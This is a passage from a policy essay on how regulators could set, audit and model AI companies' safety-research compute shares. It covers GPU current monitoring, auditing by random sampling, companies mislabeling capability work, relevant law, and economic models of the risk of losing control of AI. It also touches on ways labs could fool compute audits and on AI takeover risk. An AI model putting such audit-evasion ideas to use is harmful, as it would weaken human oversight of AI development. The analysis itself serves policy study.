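Their third requirement is also easy to test. Several experts could independently sort the same few hundred jobs, and someone could then calculate the share of compute they classified the same way. The rule would be good enough for many purposes if they agreed on 95 percent of the compute, but not if they agreed on 95 percent of the jobs and disagreed about the two largest training runs.

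### Publishing the work instead of sorting it

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a way for the government to require safety research without having to judge which work counts as safety research. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. They would publish the code and results from the safety compute, with limited exceptions. They could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

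The authors expected regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, because companies know more about their own projects and most research is probably a mixture of the two. If safety research must be published, the auditor mostly has to check that the work is public. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then be paying for chips to produce results that its competitors could read.

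This argument is weaker than it looks, because the company has to spend the 25 percent on something anyway and is choosing between publishing safety results and publishing capability results. The leading company has a good reason not to publish a better training method, since it would lose part of its lead. A company in third place loses less, and may gain if customers buy more AI when everyone's models improve. Some results may also depend on details of a company's own models and so be useful only to that company.

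Publication has a drawback for safety too. Researchers often need to run experiments on the company's newest models with its real production code, but the company won't want to reveal either. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested approved exceptions for things like code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability progress still became public.

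Because of these problems, the authors would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability. They would raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. In their model of the policy's effects, they assumed that spending 25 percent of compute on published safety research would help capability as much as spending an extra 5 percent directly on capability research, or about a fifth as much per unit of compute.

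The two minimums would leave 5 percent of compute for everything else. If all of that went to capability research, safety would receive 25 of the 30 percentage points used for research, or 83 percent of research compute. The 25 percent minimum is therefore a far more drastic change than asking for a third of research budgets, even though the figure is smaller.

The authors thought a competing idea was about as good. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the minimum for those gains. That would measure capability spillover directly, but the auditors would have to predict the value of an idea before anyone had used it, which even the researchers who came up with it often can't do.

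### How an auditor could check the figures

According to Lifland, an auditor's job is to confirm that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and to make sure there isn't more compute somewhere else.

Physical measurements could help with both. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that a chip draws while idle, while training a model and while running one (inference). A statistical model learned the pattern of current during permitted work, here idling and inference. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short time windows that contained forbidden training, even when the experimenter tried to disguise the training in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted work, a continuous monitor caught all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

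The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a monitor that performed like this, inspectors would get more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may treat later training as normal.

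Measuring electrical current can show that chips supposedly serving customers are training a model, but it probably can't show whether the training is for safety. The auditor needs the logs and someone who understands the research to determine that.

The random sample of projects would let people outside the audit look for mistakes. If 10 percent of the compute outside the capability category is mislabeled, the chance that at least one of 30 random draws hits a mislabeled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If 2 percent is mislabeled, the chance falls to 45 percent in a single report, but it becomes very high over a year of reports issued every two weeks. Readers would still have to recognize the mistake from the company's description of the project.

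The sample also covers only work labeled as something other than capability research. This suits a limit on capability research, because the dangerous error is mislabeled capability work. Measuring the safety share would also require a sample from the capability category, which contains all the mixed-purpose safety work.

Larsen and Dean concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under so much pressure to get around the limit. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. Their summary of this argument gives the percentage without a base, and for anyone interested in safety research the base makes an enormous difference:

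| If the error is 6 percent of | Error as a share of all compute | Other research in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 points | 4 points |
| All capability compute | 4 points | 4 points |
| Other research | 0.24 points | 4 points |

With either of the first two bases, the error would be at least as large as the category that contains safety research. A company could report 4 percent for other research and pass the audit even if it had done almost no such research.

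The same error would matter much less for a limit on capability research. If a company claimed to have cut capability compute from 66 to 15 percent of its total and the audit had missed another 6 points, the true figure would be 21 percent. That is 40 percent over the limit, but still a very large cut. An audit can therefore be accurate enough to show that a company has slowed down without being accurate enough to show how much safety research it does.

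### What happens when the label matters

Anthropic had little to lose by counting its mixed work as capability, because no rule limited its capability research. Under a limit, the same choice would leave less room for other capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, though they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. A tighter limit also means a company gains more from each mislabeled job. In their example, a company without a cap adds 1.5 percent to its 66 points of capability compute by hiding one point under another label, while the same point would add 6.7 percent under the cap.

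Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on resources are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they also seem "fairly easy to game". Leicht would also prepare safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much AI can improve in a given time. A company that games the resource limits could still be constrained by the other two measures.

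Teams can game the report without lying. If twenty teams each give themselves the benefit of the doubt on one borderline project, the company's total will be wrong even though every decision is defensible. Larsen and Dean worry particularly about misclassified research and about work done on outside computers, so they would have each report state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They hope this would make chief executives and boards investigate their own companies to be sure that what they had signed was true.

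A strict rule creates a different problem by discouraging some of the most useful safety research. Suppose a company has a fixed capability allowance and two possible safety projects. One has no effect on capability, so it doesn't use any of the allowance. The other would prevent three times as many dangerous answers for the same compute, but it would also make the model reason better, so it would use up allowance the company needs to train its next product. The company will probably choose the less effective project, or assign the better one to a team that has to compete for chips with everyone else.

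Supporters of the rule could answer that the better project will happen anyway because it improves the product. That is plausible today, but less so as the cap tightens and capability compute gets scarcer. Under a 15 percent cap, a project that makes a model slightly more capable and much safer would compete for compute with projects that only make it much more capable. One possible fix is to exempt part of a mixed project when its results are public, which would combine the November rule with the August one. The company would get some credit for the safety benefit, and its competitors would share the capability gain.

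Other limits avoid this classification. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares caps with a rule that companies use only models that are several months old for AI research. Elifland and romeo consider caps about as good or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger prefers to block companies from using their newest models internally. A rule about old models doesn't require anyone to separate safety from capability research as long as it covers both. But if safety researchers get an exemption to use the best models, someone has to separate the two again. The limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses would avoid the distinction altogether.

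### Measuring people's time as well as chips

Even a perfect compute report would leave out people's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Several would help fill the gap. Companies could count their researchers, use software to track how they divide their time, break down compute by activity, and calculate how much of their research spending goes to compute.

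The last figure makes it possible to combine the others. If *k* is compute's share of research spending, *c* is safety's share of the compute and *t* is its share of staff costs, safety's share of all research spending is

*kc* + (1 − *k*)*t*

This assumes that compute and staff are the only costs. The earlier example, with $6 of compute for every $1 of staff, gave a safety share of 8 percent when safety used 6 percent of compute and 20 percent of staff time. If compute were only 60 percent of spending, the same two shares would give 11.6 percent. As AI research becomes more automated and compute takes up more of the budget, staff time will affect the result less.

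Tracking time would help with people whose job titles reveal little, such as an engineer who spends two days a week on safety. But Chan and colleagues mainly want to measure how much time researchers spend on oversight. To separate safety from capability, a company would need a further rule for classifying work such as an afternoon spent making an agent cheat less. The software also raises privacy problems, since employees may not want their employer to record everything they work on.

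Two of the other measures track what research produces instead of what it costs. Researchers can compare how quickly AI systems are improving at safety and capability research tasks, and companies can ask safety staff and other teams how much AI speeds up their work. A fixed safety share could hide a large difference in how much AI helps each group. Suppose a company has 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers, all equally productive without AI. If AI doubles the output of the capability researchers but raises that of the safety researchers by only a fifth, the safety team is still 10 percent of the staff but produces only 6.3 percent of the research output. Chan and colleagues consider such a gap possible because safety progress is harder to measure, which may make safety research harder to automate.

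Companies may not want to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect figures on compute use and compute's share of spending confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but the public couldn't see which company was doing little safety research. Lifland would like public reports too, but considers independent verification more important. That priority may be right for a regulator enforcing a limit, but buyers, employees and voters couldn't use reports that only a regulator can see to compare companies.

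### What the law requires

No American law seems to require AI companies to publish their safety spending or how they divide their compute. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also notify the state of serious safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. A company can describe its tests, safeguards and decision-making in detail without giving a budget for any of them.

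The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how much computation they used to train each one and to give regulators that information on request. This figure is a total for one model's training, so it doesn't separate safety work from capability work, and it leaves out most of the experiments that never led to a model.

Federal proposals have focused on other information. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents, describe how their models should behave, and disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. It wanted companies to share information about automation trends voluntarily. Its summary of the proposed law doesn't include a requirement to report safety spending or compute. Leicht notes that some bills in Congress would rely on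 regular reports, and worries that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. It isn't clear whether any of these bills would make companies state how much of their compute goes to safety.

For now, companies can only publish such figures voluntarily, as Anthropic did. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies start by including the compute report in the framework that SB 53 already requires. That would give the report some legal weight, because the law prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

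The paper therefore proposes moving the reports into financial disclosures, or under a regulation with stronger penalties, as soon as possible. Investors can sue a public company over a materially false statement in its accounts, and executives can be personally liable. This liability would probably make companies more careful about their totals. It would do less to make them careful about the division between safety and capability unless they also published the rule they used to sort the work, because a court can't find a figure for "safety research" false until the term is defined.

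## An economic model of a fixed safety share

Even if auditors could enforce a safety share, a regulator would still have to decide how large to make it. That depends on how much danger the extra compute removes and what people give up for it. Gan built an economic model to compare the two. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts at everything, which takes 18 months in the main scenario. The catastrophe it considers is people permanently losing control of AI during those months.

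### How the model works

The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

*K* is the lab's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capability research, so *xK* is the compute used for that research. *φ*(*F*) is how productive a model of capability *F* is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold over the period as models become more capable. Gan sets *ε* at ½, so progress depends on the square root of research compute. A lab that halves its research share therefore slows down by 29 percent. It finishes only 4.1 months late because its total compute keeps growing.

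Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the risk at every later moment is multiplied by e^(−*S*). Adding 0.69 to *S* halves it. If *s* is the safety share, knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s*/0.05))

The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as from studying models already in use. The second part has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

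The regulator can take compute for safety from customers or from capability research, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, which is about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

### What more safety compute buys

If customers give up the compute and the shares stay constant, the regulator can raise the safety share to 14.8 percent, which lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending the same budget early lowers it further, to 51 percent. The lab then starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research, and the share gradually returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint.

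Early safety research helps more because it reduces nearly all of the later danger. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has less compute and weaker models to serve them with at that stage. The schedule can be simple. A rule that gives safety 26 percent at first and 5 percent after a single switch lowers the chance to 52 percent. A pledge with no schedule, like OpenAI's, would let a company provide the compute when little of the danger was left to reduce.

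Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25 percent, which early safety funding lowered to 14 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the risk added up over the whole period. Early funding cut *H* by about half in both runs, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the earlier one and from 0.29 to 0.15 in this one.

The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent from a group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, but none of the percentages here are forecasts. Gan also had no measurement of how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project had judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. Early safety funding would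 leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and a 43 percent chance if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

The starting safety share, 5 percent of all compute, is also an assumption. It equals 9.1 percent of the model's research compute, about one and a half times the share that Anthropic estimated for itself.

Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on whether customers can use capability research's chips as soon as the period ends and it no longer needs them. If they can, they lose more from a delay than from giving up some compute earlier. If they can't, they lose little from a delay, and the best constant rule takes the compute from capability research, which drops to 41 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 55 percent instead of 58 percent.

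The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, because slowing it a little then causes less delay. Gan concludes that the compute for safety should come from Anthropic's capability research, because at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 didn't go to serving paying customers. But some of that spending wasn't for research, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

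### When safety research also advances capability

A real regulator wouldn't know how well safety research works, so Gan tested what happens if the regulator has to fix constant shares before finding out. The test covers 13 versions of the technology. Among other things, they differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, whether danger continues after the period ends, and whether safety work also advances capability.

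Gan compared 11,804 combinations of shares by their regret, which is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than under the best constant shares the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge. The chosen combination has the smallest worst-case regret among those that stay within both limits in all 13 versions. If customers can use the freed chips right away, it gives 50 percent to capability research and 14.5 percent to safety. These are some of the results:

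| Version of the technology | Chance of catastrophe at a 5 percent safety share | At 14.5 percent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0 percent | 58.1 percent | 0.0 points |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9 percent | 96.8 percent | 0.0 points |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1 percent | 30.7 percent | 0.0 points |
| Capability spillover | 75.0 percent | 58.7 percent | 5.4 points |
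| Spillover, and learning that grows with total compute | 59.2 percent | 36.2 percent | 5.9 points |
| Spillover, weak productivity and knowledge that loses value | 98.6 percent | 98.1 percent | 0.2 points |

In the ten versions without spillover, committing in advance causes little regret, at most 0.15 points at this budget, even if customers can't use the freed chips. The safety technology doesn't affect how fast capability grows or what customers lose in these versions, so the regulator knows beforehand which shares fit the budget. The ranking of those shares hardly changes either. The risk of catastrophe can still be high when regret is low. When safety research is a quarter as productive, the extra compute lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one point, and no other constant share tested within the budget does better.

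In the three spillover versions, five units of safety compute advance capability as much as one unit of capability research. The equation for capability growth therefore replaces *x* with *x* + 0.2*s*, adjusted to keep the starting path the same. This sum rises 3.7 percent, from 51 (50 + 1) at the original shares to 52.9 (50 + 2.9) at the chosen shares. Because the equation takes the square root of the sum, capability grows only about 1.8 percent faster, and the lab finishes around six days early. Even if each unit of safety compute advanced capability as much as a unit of capability research, the lab would finish less than a month early.

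The faster progress does little harm by itself, raising the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Most of the regret comes from a missed opportunity. Customers get better models and the freed chips slightly sooner, so they lose less to safety than the regulator expected. In Gan's units of service value, customers lose about 0.39 for each percentage point of compute taken from them, and the earlier finish gives back roughly 0.13.

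By a rough calculation from these figures, a regulator who knew this could require a safety share of around 19 percent without reducing capability research. The best choice made with that knowledge would lower the chance of catastrophe to 53.2 percent. But the regulator can't set the share at 19 percent in advance, because customers would lose more than the limit allows if there turned out to be no spillover.

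Knowing which safety work is mixed-purpose is therefore valuable. In the model, finding out whether there is spillover would cut the worst-case regret from 5.9 points to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. That comparison assumes free and perfect information, and Gan tried only one strength of spillover. Keeping the share constant over time does about as much harm as not knowing about spillover. Even with no uncertainty, the best constant share funded by customers leaves the chance of catastrophe 6.7 points higher than the best front-loaded schedule.

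I think the result makes mixed-purpose work look somewhat better than it is. The model has no rival lab that could copy the capability gains and speed up in response. It also assumes that the regulator knows the true division of compute. Only an audit could catch a lab that relabeled 9.5 percentage points of capability research as safety research and changed nothing else. That lab would report a 14.5 percent safety share, but the chance of catastrophe would stay at 75 percent.

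### Whether companies would fund the work anyway

The lab in Gan's model follows the regulator's instructions, but a real company would adjust whatever the regulator left it free to choose. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models labs that race each other. When safety had a fixed 25 percent share, the labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, up from 50 percent. The chance of catastrophe still fell, to 53.6 percent, so this shift offset only part of the benefit. The model probably exaggerates the shift, because its labs have no reason to serve customers.

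A company could also adjust its safety spending. In September 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, argued that companies fund safety until another dollar of it earns them as much as another dollar of capability research. Safety work earns money by protecting the brand and preventing lawsuits and regulation. If someone else does safety work that a company would have paid for, the company can spend less on safety, so the outside work adds roughly nothing.

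Suppose a company wants $100 million of work on preventing harmful answers, and a foundation pays for $20 million of it and publishes the results. If the company then cuts its own spending to $80 million, the total is still $100 million, and the company has $20 million more for other things, including capability research.

The post makes exceptions for work that matters for extreme risks but has little commercial value, and for people who do a better job than commercial incentives would require. It also describes a second adjustment, in which visible failures make companies and governments more careful, the extra care reduces visible failures, and attention then fades. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, also reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026), fits the first half of this cycle. It is evidence that a failure can raise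 safety effort, but not that outside safety work lowers it.

The company adjusts fully only if the foundation's work is a close substitute for its own. The foundation's work may instead make the company's next project more useful. For example, a new test for deception gives the safety team problems to fix. The company might also put some of the $20 million it saved back into safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that shares outsiders' concerns but faces pressure from competitors. If progress on capability has diminishing returns, giving this developer more resources of any kind leads it to spend more on safety.

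*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI providers fund some safety work themselves because business customers will pay more for safer AI, but subsidies still increase total safety spending. A subsidy that covers part of every dollar a company spends on safety makes additional work cheaper, whereas giving the company finished research may just replace work it had planned.

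Evidence from other kinds of research also goes against full adjustment. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied industries in developed countries and firms in France, using changes in defense spending to isolate the effect of government funding. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research and development led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. Defense research differs from AI safety research, and this money often went to the firms themselves, but the result still makes it hard to assume that private spending will fall whenever someone else pays.

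Companies can also respond to better safety by taking more risk, as drivers may do when cars become safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, another forum post, shows that the added risk can cancel the whole benefit even if the company does no safety work. Suppose outsiders do an amount *S* of safety work, a company chooses a capability level *C*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*). If the company values success at *C* and a catastrophe at zero, its best choice is *C* = *S*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then e^(−1), or 37 percent, no matter how much safety work outsiders do. This extreme result requires the value of capability to the company to grow without limit. The post does not estimate how large the effect is for AI.

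The forum argument points to a real problem with safety shares, although commercially useful safety work can still add something. A share counts all of a company's safety work, while a policy's benefit comes only from the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If a company would have spent 6 percent of its research budget on safety anyway, a 10 percent minimum adds at most 4 percentage points. The extra work might also be less useful than what the company would have done anyway. Redwood Research warns that a company under pressure from people with different priorities will choose measures that satisfy those people, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

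### Setting the total by expected benefit

Another approach is to estimate how much safety spending is worth its cost, regardless of its ratio to capability spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on preventing a death. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

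In the main calculation, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within the next ten years or so. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. People should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. They reach that point at 15.8 percent of output a year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. This calculation puts no value on future generations, and counting one the size of today's population raises the spending to 29.5 percent.

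Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did too little to reduce it. For instance, if spending could remove only a tenth of the 1 percent risk instead of half, and nothing else changed, the best level would be zero.

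One percent of US output is about $290 billion a year, roughly 30 times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. Jones's figures cover spending on anything that reduces the risk, not just research at AI companies, so they can't be converted into a share of a company's budget. They also don't depend directly on capability spending. If companies doubled their spending on capability research and the danger stayed the same, the best amount of safety spending wouldn't change, but its share of the total would fall.

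Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large number in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at risk estimates near the bottom of the range among AI experts. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. They contrast it with the estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI papers are about safety and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". That may be true, but the size of the underinvestment can't be measured by comparing a share of papers with a share of consumption.

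Jones's method would make classifying mixed-purpose work less important, since a project would be judged by how much danger it removed for its cost. But someone would have to estimate that effect, and Jones's range for it runs from almost nothing to 99 percent of the removable risk eliminated by spending one year's output. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. They could collect the tax without classifying how anyone uses compute, but would still have to decide which research the money could fund.
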